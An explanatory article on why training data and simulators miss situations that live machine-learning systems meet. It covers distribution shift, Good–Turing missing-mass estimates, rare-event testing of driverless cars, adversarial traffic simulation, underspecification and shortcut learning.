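# Why training data and simulators cannot anticipate everything a live system meets

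## Training data, simulators and live systems: the background

Machine learning makes software from examples. To build a system that filters spam or steers a car through traffic, engineers collect recorded cases, or write a simulator to generate them, and let an algorithm adjust a model until its outputs fit those cases. This replaces writing the rules by hand. After release, the model has to handle new cases. The training distribution gives the probability of each situation appearing in the data or simulator used to build the system, and the live distribution gives the probability of each situation appearing once the system is in use. Any difference between the two is a distribution shift.

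Training data always differs somewhat from what a live system meets, because recordings come from particular places and stop on a particular day. The difference does not always matter. A spam filter may work for months on messages written after it was trained, while a driverless car may stop in the middle of a single unusual junction. A more precise account depends on what training and testing measure.

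### Fitting a model and testing it

A model is a function f with adjustable numbers inside it, the parameters. It takes an input x, such as the text of an e-mail, and returns a guess at y, such as whether the e-mail is spam. A loss function L(f(x), y) scores how bad the guess is, and training adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss over the n recorded cases:

R_emp(f) = (1/n) × Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

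Statisticians call a model's average loss on its training sample the empirical risk. Developers want to lower the true risk, which is the average loss over every case the model could meet, weighted by how probable each one is. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) explain in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* that lowering the empirical risk also lowers the true risk only if the sample is large and the live cases come from the same distribution as the sample.

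A low loss on the training cases is weak evidence that a model will do well on new ones. The textbook chapter *Generalization in Classification* notes that a program that simply memorises its examples will score perfectly on them and may have to guess at anything new. Developers therefore hold some data back from training and measure the error there. The companion chapter *Generalization* explains that a model's error on its training cases is a biased estimate because the finished model depends on those cases. The model does not depend on the held-out cases, so measuring its error on them is an ordinary problem of estimating an average from a sample. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the split the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends.

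The standard deviation of an error rate estimated from n held-out cases is at most √(0.25/n). About 2,500 cases bring it down to 0.01, and 10,000 give roughly 95% confidence that the estimate is within 0.01 of the true rate. A stricter bound, which holds for any finite sample, requires about 15,000. These numbers do not grow with the complexity of the task, but they assume that nobody has used the test set to choose the model. A team that compares 20 models on the same held-out cases may be unable to rule out a misleading score for at least one of them.

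Held-out loss is still a central metric at the largest laboratories. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that AI developers should adopt it as a common measure of progress, and published OpenAI's figures as a start. Those figures cover 13 models tested on one fixed set of held-out text from OpenAI's codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed them and found that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. This is strong evidence about how well models predict OpenAI's code, but the held-out test alone can't show that the result carries over to other text or to work that isn't prediction.

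*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) describes the assumption that cases are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) as fundamental to most machine learning. Under this assumption, the training cases and the cases awaiting a prediction come independently from one unknown distribution. "Identically distributed" means that the probabilities stay the same, and "independent" means that one case carries no information about the next beyond what the distribution already implies. Independence fails more often than people notice. For example, ten thousand video frames from one drive on one wet evening are far from ten thousand independent cases. A system that acts can also break independence through its own actions. If a car drifts towards the kerb, its next view comes from nearer the kerb, and one error can lead to another.

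### What a simulator consists of

Recordings are incomplete for a system that acts, because a log shows what happened after a driver braked but not what would have happened otherwise. A simulator supplies the missing outcomes by generating situations and responding to the system's actions. The part under test is the policy, the rule (usually a trained network) that chooses actions from observations. When those actions affect what the policy observes next, the setting is called a closed loop.

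Fu, Gulino and colleagues (2023) built Waymax, a driving simulator, at Waymo and Google DeepMind. Users can replace each of its components, which makes it convenient to examine part by part.

A simulator needs starting situations. Waymax takes them from more than 100,000 nine-second recordings of real driving and places every car, cyclist and pedestrian according to the first second of the recording. *TerraZero* (2026) can do the same or place vehicles in the lanes at random. Either way, people have chosen where the recording cars drove or what range the random numbers may take.

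A simulator needs a rule for what happens next. One option in Waymax is a bicycle model, a few equations that turn acceleration and steering into a new position. *BoschDreams-7V* (2026) uses a kinematic version, which describes motion without forces, so simulated cars cannot skid. In the same simulator, the policy can change its controls only once every 0.8 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 11 metres.

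Waymax does not simulate sensors. Its policies receive the positions of surrounding vehicles directly, on the reasoning that planning is mostly a matter of behaviour rather than perception. AlpaSim, an open-source simulator from NVIDIA, does simulate camera images. According to *OpenLongTail* (2026), it reconstructs real scenes from driving logs and renders new images from the simulated car's current position. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) replaces that renderer with a generative video model. A model trained on synthetic images can learn features that are peculiar to the simulator. In an example from the textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a company trained a roadside detector on images from a game engine. The detector did very well on other images from the engine but failed disastrously in a real car, because it had learned to recognise the single texture that the engine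 used for every roadside.

A simulator also needs a way to move other road users. The simplest choice is to replay what they did in the log, as in the AlpaSim tests of *Lao Siji* (2026), but then a driver whom the policy cuts off carries on as though nothing had happened. Waymax also offers the intelligent driver model, a formula that sets a vehicle's speed from the distance and relative speed of whatever is directly ahead. These simulated drivers brake but never swerve, because they keep to their recorded path. Fu and colleagues found that policies trained by trial and error could overfit to such drivers, learning to suit them in particular. Learned models of road users are more flexible, but the usual test of their realism is how probable they make the human driving in the logs, as *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) explains. That test gives no credit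 for a realistic reaction that no log contains.

The last component is a scorer. Waymax counts a collision when the rectangles representing two objects overlap as seen from above, so a near miss scores the same as passing at a safe distance. It also flags acceleration above 6 m/s² as physically infeasible. Its developers set that limit slightly above the approximate maximum in their logs, so an evasive manoeuvre with clearly higher acceleration than any in the logs would count as impossible.

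A language-model agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks with software tools. Simulators for these agents have the same parts. In *τ-bench* (2024), a written task sets the starting point, a database and its tools determine what each action does, and a simulated customer follows an instruction that the agent cannot see. The agent can see the database only through its tools. Its score depends on whether the database ends up in the state that the task's annotators marked as correct, and on what the agent told the customer.

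Each of these parts is an assumption, whether somebody wrote it down or a model learned it from data. Waymo (2026) announced a simulator built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. The simulator generates matching camera and lidar data (lidar measures distance with laser light) for scenes the company's fleet never recorded, including a tornado and an encounter with an elephant. This greatly widens the range of situations a simulation can start from. However, the elephant's movements depend on what the model learned from the videos, and Waymo's announcement offers demonstrations rather than measurements of how closely such scenes match real ones. The difference between a system's performance in a simulator and its performance in the world is called the sim-to-real gap.

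### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write P(x, y) for the probability of meeting input x together with correct answer y. It splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x)

The joint probability P(x, y) is the product of P(x), how common each input is, and P(y | x), how likely each answer is given that input. It also equals P(y) P(x | y). Researchers classify distribution shifts by which factor changes and which stays fixed.

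A crude spam filter might check only whether a message contains a link and block every message that does. Here are 1,000 messages from its training data, beside 1,000 live messages under each kind of shift.

| Per 1,000 messages | Training | Covariate shift | Label shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam with a link (blocked) | 160 | 400 | 16 | 60 |
| Good mail with a link (blocked) | 40 | 100 | 49 | 140 |
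| Spam without a link (delivered) | 40 | 25 | 4 | 40 |
| Good mail without a link (delivered) | 760 | 475 | 931 | 760 |
| Wrong decisions | 80 | 125 | 53 | 180 |
| Share of messages with links that are spam | 80% | 80% | 25% | 30% |

In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) does not. For example, links now appear in half of all messages instead of a fifth, but a message with a link is still spam four times in five. The filter should still block messages with links, but it makes more errors overall because it was always less accurate on these messages and now receives more of them.

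In label shift, P(y) changes but P(x | y) does not. Spam has dropped from 20% of mail to 2%, while spam and legitimate messages each look the same as before. As González and colleagues stress, P(y | x) also changes, and three out of four blocked messages are now legitimate. But the overall error rate has fallen from 8% to 5.3%, so a developer watching only the average would see an improvement, even though switching the filter off would lower the rate to 2%.

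Concept shift is a change in P(y | x). Here recipients have decided that they want newsletters after all, and newsletters tend to carry links. The error rate has more than doubled, but the proportion of messages with links has not changed, so monitoring the inputs would not reveal the shift. González and colleagues call this the hardest kind of shift for any learned model, because the model could not have learned the change and correcting for it usually requires new labelled examples.

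The types of shift are harder to tell apart in live data than they look in the table. Suppose half of incoming messages suddenly contain links. This fits both the covariate shift above and a label shift in which spam has risen to 60% of mail, so that 96% of messages with links are spam. Only labels for some of the new messages can show which shift has happened. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) also treats the two as impossible to distinguish from data alone under its assumptions. It credits the notion of covariate shift to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira.

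Real cases also don't always fit the scheme neatly. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a start-up that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Healthy older men were hard to recruit, so the company used students as its healthy comparison group. The two groups were easy to separate because they differed in age, hormones, diet and much else unrelated to the disease, and according to the chapter, the usual corrections would probably not have rescued the data. Tamang and colleagues classify a different problem as concept shift, in which a classifier trained only on dogs and cats is given a fox. And if the live distribution can differ from the training distribution without restriction, the training data provides no basis for learning, because the inputs could stay the same while every "cat" became a "dog".

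### Unseen is different from mishandled

Whether a situation was in the training data does not determine whether the system handles it well. Held-out testing depends on this, since every held-out e-mail is new to the filter and good models still get most of them right. *Environment and Distribution Shift* notes that models sometimes work despite larger changes too. Being in the data does not guarantee success either, since the filter blocks all 40 good messages with links in the training column above.

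Whether a situation counts as "unseen" also depends on how precisely it is described. Every camera image is new if compared pixel by pixel, but hardly any are new if described only as "car ahead, dry road". It is more useful to consider kinds of situation, and statisticians can estimate the total probability of the kinds nobody has yet observed, which is called the missing mass.

The car industry's standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system's specification or performance falls short. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, summarise its scheme, which sorts scenarios into four areas according to whether they are known and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. The size of an area represents the number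 of scenarios in it, not the risk, which depends on how often they occur and how much harm they do. A thousand unknown scenarios in which the car slows down may matter less than one known scenario in which it fails to slow down. "Known" means known to the engineers, and a large log can easily contain situations that no engineer has looked at.

"Behaviour" is also ambiguous in this literature. ISO's draft standard *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021) defines an action as an act or behaviour of any actor in a scene, where an actor may be a person, another system or anything else that interacts with the function under study. Live behaviour therefore includes both what other actors do, such as a pedestrian stepping out, and how the system responds, and training data and simulators can miss either.

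### Two versions of the claim

The claim that preparation cannot anticipate everything has a strong form and a weaker one. In the strong form, no unforeseen event can be ruled out. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023) comes close to this, describing automated driving as an "open context" that cannot feasibly be specified in full and whose operating domain, the conditions in which the system is allowed to run, is unpredictable. In the weaker form, some situations will always be unforeseen, but developers can measure their share and reduce it. ISO 21448 builds on the weaker form. According to Reichenbächer and colleagues, it calls for an argument that the remaining risk is sufficiently low, with statistical testing for the unknown scenarios.

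The strong form of the claim, that training data and simulators cannot anticipate everything, is hard to dispute but establishes little, because it is equally true of a car that meets a surprise every hundred miles and one that meets a surprise every hundred million. It does support a practical requirement in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that a vehicle have an acceptably safe response when an unforeseen event forces it out of its operating domain at short notice.

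The weaker form is more useful and easier to get wrong because it gives a number. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a review of methods for generating test scenarios, notes that the standard suggests 16 ways of evaluating the remaining risk but doesn't supply the number or probability of hazardous scenarios. Those have to come from data that resemble the live distribution, which is uncertain before release. Reichenbächer and colleagues conclude that only recordings from customers' vehicles would be representative enough. The standard requires manufacturers to define a monitoring process before release and to run it for as long as the vehicles are in operation.

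## Rare situations: how much stays unseen after any amount of data

A development team can use its log to estimate the missing mass, which is the total probability of unseen kinds of situation. The team divides the number of kinds that appear exactly once in the log by the total number of events. This is called the Good–Turing estimate, after Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who published it in 1953.

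### The Good–Turing estimate

Suppose the log holds n independent events, and take one kind of event with probability p. The chance that it never appears in the log is (1 − p)ⁿ, and if it never appears it adds p to the missing mass. Summing over all kinds gives

Expected missing mass after n events = Σ p (1 − p)ⁿ

The chance that the same kind appears exactly once is n p (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, because any of the n events could be the one. Summing over all kinds and dividing by n gives

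Expected value of (kinds seen once ÷ n) = Σ p (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The right-hand side is the expected missing mass after n − 1 events, which in a long log is nearly the same as after n. Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, mention a more intuitive reading. Suppose we remove each event from the log in turn and look for another of its kind among the rest. We find none only when the kind was seen once, so the share of the log made up of such events is the share that would have been new.

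If a log of 10,000 events contains 120 kinds seen only once, the estimated share of future events whose kind is absent from the log is 120/10,000, or 1.2%. A system that meets a million events a day would then meet about 12,000 such events daily. The estimate is fairly stable. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian, 2014) shows that when events arrive at random times, the variance of the number of kinds seen once is no larger than its expected value. A count of 120 would typically vary by about 11, which moves the estimate by about a tenth of a percentage point.

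Violating the independence assumption causes a larger error. If a car films an overturned lorry for ten seconds and engineers log every frame as an event, the lorry appears hundreds of times instead of once, and the estimate comes out too low. The 1.2% also applies only to the streets and seasons covered by the log. Dividing the events into finer kinds would give a higher figure, since more kinds would appear only once.

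### Heavy and thin tails

More data lowers the missing mass, but the rate depends on how probability is spread over the rare kinds. Suppose the k-th most common kind has probability 0.61/k² (the 0.61 makes the probabilities add up to one). A log of n events will probably contain the kinds whose probability is well above 1/n and lack those well below it. The cutoff is near k = 0.78√n, and the kinds beyond it have a total probability of roughly 0.78/√n. A theorem quoted by Ben-Hamou and colleagues gives the exact limit, 0.69/√n. Both formulas shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so cutting the missing mass tenfold takes a hundred times as much data.

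In a thin tail, probabilities drop much faster. If each kind is half as common as the one before, the missing mass averages about 1.44/n, so ten times the data cuts it to a tenth. A tail can also be heavier than 1/k². The table shows how many of every million new events are expected to be of unseen kinds.

| Events already logged | Each kind half as common as the last | Probability ∝ 1/k² | Probability ∝ 1/k^1.25 |
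|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 140 | 6,900 | 170,000 |
| 1 million | 1.4 | 690 | 68,000 |
| 100 million | 0.014 | 69 | 27,000 |
| Extra data for a tenfold cut | 10 times | 100 times | 100,000 times |

In general, when probabilities fall as 1/k^(1/α), with α between 0 and 1, the missing mass falls as n^(α−1). Ben-Hamou and colleagues give a simple estimate of α: the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of kinds seen. In the earlier example, if the 10,000 events fall into 240 kinds, α is about 0.5, and cutting the missing mass from 1.2% to 0.12% takes a million events. If they fall into only 150 kinds, α is about 0.8, and the same reduction takes a billion.

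A team might not notice the difference for a while, because doubling the log should reveal about 99 new kinds in the first case and 111 in the second, according to another of their formulas.

No method can estimate the missing mass reliably for every possible tail. Mossel and Ohannessian prove this with thin-tailed distributions in which each kind is about half as common as the last. They split the rare kinds into unequal pairs and show that two such distributions can produce identical samples even though their missing masses differ by a ratio of 7 to 5. An estimator gives the same answer for identical samples, so it must be wrong about at least one of the distributions. The proof guarantees only a small error of at least one part in 10,000, with a probability of at least one in 10,000. It rules out a universal guarantee, but it doesn't affect a team with a heavy-tailed log. For power-law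 tails, the relative error of the Good–Turing estimate shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, and *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) shows that hardly any estimator could converge faster.

### Koopman's argument about surprises

*Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) makes the practical case for worrying about heavy tails with two examples. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average, and its developer tests it for a billion miles. In the first, there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. Testing turns up every kind about ten times, and with luck the developer fixes them all. In the second, there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. Testing turns up about 1% of them, and fixing all of those increases the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to only 1.01 million.

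Both developers record about 1,000 surprises, so their surprise rates look the same, but they differ in how many future surprises will be of kinds they have never seen. The Good–Turing estimate of that share is the number of kinds recorded exactly once divided by the total number of surprises. It is close to zero for the first developer, whose log has almost no such kinds, and roughly 99% for the second, whose log has about 990. Fixing problems one at a time is unlikely to help much when almost every problem is new.

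Koopman's numbers are hypothetical, and when he proposed on a slide that real driving looks like his second example, he put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". He has since become more definite, arguing in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that companies have spent tens of billions of dollars learning that there are too many unusual situations to catch them all. He thinks the useful question is whether they can catch enough to make the remaining risk tolerable, and that doing so is at least a decade away, if it is possible at all. But the spending doesn't establish the shape of the tail, and to do that, developers would have to publish how many kinds of surprise they have seen once, twice and so on.

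### Counting combinations

Driving scenes can also vary in too many ways for a fleet to record every combination. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) cites a scheme that sorts the elements of a driving scene into six layers: road geometry, road furniture and rules, temporary changes, moving objects, environmental conditions and digital information. Suppose engineers pick 20 factors from these layers and give each five possible values. That makes 5²⁰ combinations, or about 95 trillion. A fleet that logged a million new combinations every day would need about 260,000 years to record them all.

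Most of these combinations need no response of their own. A car should brake for a child in the road whether the van parked nearby is white or blue. If the correct response never depended on more than two factors at once, developers would need to cover only 4,750 pairs of values. With a limit of three factors, they would need to cover 142,500 triples. Many combinations are also impossible or nearly so, and a network that generalises well doesn't need an example of every combination. If each combination were counted as a separate kind, almost every event in the log would be the only one of its kind. The Good–Turing estimate would then be close to 100%, but that figure would depend more on how the events were labelled than on the actual danger.

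Still, some combinations of familiar things change what a car should do. In Koopman's example, if a pedestrian is resting a hand on a fixed stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and go. If a construction worker is holding the sign, the car should stay where it is until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". Any decent training set contains people, poles and stop signs. But the right action depends on whether the pole is fixed in the ground, and clues to that, such as high-visibility clothing or visible roadworks, may be missing. The argument from combinations depends on how many interactions like this exist, which the 10¹⁴ figure does not estimate.

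### What a run without failures proves

Developers can avoid counting kinds altogether and simply measure how often the system fails. If it fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.00

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. A thousand trials without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000.

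The same rule limits the probability of any one kind of event that is absent from a log. If engineers name a kind in advance and find no examples among 10,000 events, the limit is 0.03%. In the earlier example, all the absent kinds together had an estimated probability of 1.2%, forty times as much. The chance of meeting some unseen hazard can therefore be much higher than the limit for any one of them.

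The best-known application is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report. Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no worse than the American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

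That was a lower bound, since it assumed a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock calculated that measuring a similar fatality rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving, with about 96 deaths, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Google's fleet at the time had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. Crashes and injuries are far more common than deaths, and Kalra and Paddock found that a few million failure-free miles could be enough for those.

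Fleets are now much larger, so 275 million miles no longer looks out of reach, but it is less clear whether driving that far would prove what the calculation assumes. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contribution to an engineers' mailing list, Koopman (2025) points out that every software update or change in the surroundings may invalidate the miles driven before it. On the strictest reading, a company that updated its software weekly would have to drive all 275 million miles within a week. He adds that the human fatality rate varies greatly with conditions, and that companies have an incentive to choose a flattering comparison.

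The strict reading goes too far, because most updates leave most of the system unchanged and developers have other evidence of safety. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* also describes work on how failure-free driving adds to engineers' prior confidence, including when the car or its use has changed. This approach is more realistic than treating the car as a black box, but the resulting confidence depends heavily on the prior confidence, and strong claims remain hard to prove.

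Short tests of language models miss rare failures for the same reason. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. A single harmless random answer shows, at 95% confidence, only that the model answers that request harmfully less than 95% of the time. In a service that handles a million requests a day, a one-in-a-million failure happens about once a day.

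### The curse of rarity

Rare events are also hard to learn from even when they are in the data. A training algorithm adjusts a network's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. It finds this direction from the gradient, which it estimates by averaging over a batch of examples. If one example in a million contains a dangerous situation and a batch holds 1,000 examples, about 999 batches in 1,000 contain nothing dangerous. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) calls this the curse of rarity.

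They compare two ways of estimating the gradient. The first averages over all the examples, and the second replaces the contribution of every ordinary example with zero. If the ordinary examples cancel out on average, both have the same expected value, but the first is much noisier. Liu and Feng define the rarity r of the critical events as −log₁₀ of their probability and prove, under a further assumption, that

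variance using all examples ≥ 10ʳ × variance using critical examples only

For one-in-a-million events, r is 6, so the variance is at least a million times larger. This also assumes that the typical size of an example's gradient doesn't depend on whether the example is critical. They expect this to be roughly true at the start of training, when the parameters are random. As the network fits the ordinary examples, their gradients shrink, so the penalty should be smaller than the theorem suggests. Liu and Feng report that ordinary examples often outnumber safety-critical ones by more than a million to one in driving perception tasks, while the usual rebalancing methods cope with ratios up to about a thousand to one. The problem also gets worse as cars become safer, because they produce fewer dangerous situations to learn from.

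Liu and Feng also argue that the real difficulty is rarity in a complicated environment, and that the shape of the tail is not essential. This is persuasive as an account of training, where the gradient is weak whether the critical examples belong to ten kinds or ten thousand. But it does not account for Koopman's two imaginary cars. They meet surprises equally rarely, yet fixing the observed surprises makes the first car safe and does almost nothing for the second.

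### Adversarial traffic

If ordinary traffic contains too few dangerous moments, a simulator can supply more. Feng and colleagues trained simulated drivers to create them. Their method discards every time step in which a crash could not happen soon and joins up the rest, so the neural network controlling the drivers learns only from critical moments. In one experiment, the network controlled the eight vehicles nearest to the car under test and was rewarded whenever that car crashed. It learned to cause crashes after the method discarded 99.3% of the time steps, while an otherwise identical network trained on every step made no progress.

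A simulator full of hostile drivers says little by itself about how often a car would crash in normal traffic. Feng and colleagues therefore had the other vehicles drive normally most of the time, with a selected vehicle making a dangerous move at selected moments, and they corrected for the extra danger afterwards. The correction is a standard technique called importance sampling:

crash rate = average of [crash (1 or 0) × P(x)/q(x)]

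Here x is everything the other vehicles do during a test, P(x) is its probability in natural traffic, and q(x) is its probability in the adversarial simulator. If a dangerous cut-in happens once in 10,000 opportunities in natural traffic and once in 10 in the simulator, a simulated crash that follows a cut-in counts as a thousandth of a crash. In tests on 400 metres of two-lane motorway, the tested car crashed in about 3 of every 1,000 adversarial runs. Within the precision of the test, the weighted results agreed with the natural rate of about 1.6 crashes per 10 million runs.

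The gain lies in how many tests it takes to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

| Setting | Tests needed in natural traffic | Tests needed in adversarial traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated motorway, 2 lanes, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated motorway, 3 lanes, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
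| Real car on a motorway test track | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 times |

On the tracks, a real car running open-source driving software responded to virtual vehicles. Angell and colleagues apply the same correction to language models. They alter a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, then reweight the results to account for the change. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the unaltered model. They also use extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, to extrapolate to new requests.

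These large reductions in testing apply only to events that the simulator can already produce. Feng and colleagues varied the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, two of the six layers. Their simulated drivers could accelerate, brake and change lanes. A mattress falling off a lorry had a probability of zero in both the natural and the adversarial traffic, so reweighting could not recover it. They call the estimate unbiased in the sense that it matches their model of natural traffic on average. If that model leaves something out, the adversarial tests produce the same wrong estimate as the natural ones, a thousand times faster.

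### Does a large enough fleet cover the tail?

Fleets now record so much data that there is good reason to worry less about rare situations of kinds engineers have already identified. A situation that occurs once in ten million events will appear about a thousand times in ten billion. Koopman's team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. Once engineers know about such a problem, they can search a large log for yellow raincoats, measure how common they are, give them more weight in training and build simulated scenes around them.

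A larger dataset helps less with kinds of events nobody has named. The recordings may well contain them, but an engineer can't search for something without some description of it. Automatic labelling can hide the problem. If software assigns every event to one of 500 fixed categories, a large log will soon contain many examples of each. The number of categories seen only once then falls to zero, and so does the Good–Turing estimate, however strange the events inside the categories are. To get a meaningful estimate, a team has to have people or software describe a random sample of events without a fixed list.

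A growing fleet also meets more new situations in total, even while each car meets fewer. Under the 1/k² tail, a fleet that has logged a million events and meets another million a day runs into about 690 events a day of unseen kinds. If both numbers are a hundred times larger, the rate per event falls to a tenth, but the daily total rises to 6,900. Many of these events will be harmless, but such growth would fit the report in The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) that the company's cars keep meeting unexpected situations as it expands to 15 US cities. The number of odd incidents can therefore rise while the cars get safer per mile, so checking whether they are getting safer requires dividing incidents by miles driven.

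## What a finite dataset leaves undecided about new inputs

A situation missing from the training data does no harm if the system still handles it correctly. That depends on the rule training produced, and a finite set of examples always fits more than one rule.

Suppose a spam filter can check whether a message contains a link, whether it has an attachment, and whether the sender is a stranger. That allows eight kinds of message, but only four appear in the training data, because every message with a link comes from a stranger and is spam, and every message without one comes from a known contact and is legitimate. A rule that blocks messages with links and a rule that blocks messages from strangers both score 100% on the training data and on held-out messages from the same distribution. But they give opposite answers when a known contact sends a link or a stranger sends a message without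 one. A million more messages of the same four kinds would not help the developer choose between the rules.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

The training data contains no examples of the other four kinds. Each could be spam or legitimate, so 2⁴ = 16 complete rules fit the data perfectly. For any one unseen kind, eight of those rules block it and eight deliver it. If all 16 are equally likely to be true, every filter, including one that decides by coin toss, gets two of the four unseen kinds right on average.

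The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996, extends this count to all learning algorithms. If every possible way of assigning answers to inputs has equal weight, all algorithms have the same expected error on inputs outside the training set.

This does not prove that machine learning cannot generalise, or that no algorithm is better than another in practice, because it relies on the very strange assumption that all possible rules should be weighted equally. A filter that distinguishes 1,000 kinds of message has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible rules, and fewer than one in 2¹⁰⁰ of them can be described in fewer than 900 bits. Almost all the worlds in the average are therefore ones in which spam follows no pattern. In the real world, similar messages should usually be treated alike, and an algorithm that assumes so will beat one that doesn't.

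The theorem establishes that this assumption must come from outside the training examples. Engineers supply it, often without stating it, when they choose a network type and training method. A preference for simple rules is a common choice and usually a good one, but it doesn't help with the filter above because "block links" and "block strangers" are equally simple.

### Underspecification

The same ambiguity appears in real systems. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Developers often treat such models as interchangeable.

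One of the paper's examples is a standard model of an epidemic. Each infected person initially infects β others a day and stays infectious for D days, so early cases grow at a rate of about β − 1/D per day. If the observed rate is 0.1, then β = 0.6 with D = 2 fits the early data, and so does β = 0.15 with D = 20. The first pair implies that 1.5% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second implies 30%. Early case counts alone, however precise, cannot show which pair is correct.

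D'Amour and colleagues then ran the experiment on neural networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on the same labelled photographs from the ImageNet collection. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets things such as a network's initial parameters and the order of its training examples. Their accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary held-out photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on pixelated versions of the photographs, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The team also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a network that other researchers had already trained on a much larger collection. These copies did far better on the pixelated photographs, but their accuracy still varied more on those than on the ordinary ones.

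Their medical experiments used ten networks for detecting eye disease in retinal photographs and ten for classifying skin conditions. Within each group, training again differed only in the random seed. The retinal networks diverged more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data, and the skin networks differed in their accuracy across skin types. A random seed has no medical meaning, so the performance a hospital gets from one of these networks depends partly on chance.

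Underspecification explains only part of the problem. In the ImageNet experiment, pixelation lowered the average network's score by 56 points, far more than the differences between seeds. Differences between models account for much more of the problem in Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting breast cancer that has spread. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained a range of models with different seeds and tested them on images from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Models that were 95% accurate on held-out images from the original hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new one, so the held-out score was almost no help in predicting which models would work there.

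### Shortcuts

A network can also learn the wrong rule even when the training data contains evidence against that rule. Researchers call this shortcut learning. The network relies on a feature that usually goes with the right answer in training but isn't reliably connected to it.

The best-known test is Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds. In about 95% of the training images, waterbirds appear over water and landbirds over land. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, measured accuracy for each combination of bird and background. With ordinary training, accuracy on the worst combination was only 57.3%, even though the other 5% of the training images were evidence that the background was unreliable.

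Kumar's explanation is that the network classifies most images by a shared rule and fits the exceptions one by one, so a small fixed change to an image flips the network's answer much more often for exceptions than for other images. Kumar used these flips to find the exceptions and gave them more weight in a new round of training. Accuracy on the worst combination rose to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the developer knew from the start which images were exceptions.

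Training can favour the background even when the shape of the bird is a better guide. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, show that this can happen even in easy tasks, and they identify two causes. The geometric cause is that a classifier may be able to fit the training set with smaller parameters, which training tends to favour, if it uses the unreliable feature for most examples and memorises the rest. The statistical cause is that gradient descent gives weight to any feature that correlates with the answer and may take impractically long to remove it.

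Kumar's result shows that repairs are possible, but their success is easy to overestimate. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) compared several methods and found that the corrected models scored significantly higher in validation than on the final test. In all but one of its datasets, each group of exceptions had only two examples. A model that guesses between two answers gets both examples right a quarter of the time, so a developer who tries enough settings will find one that appears to solve the problem.

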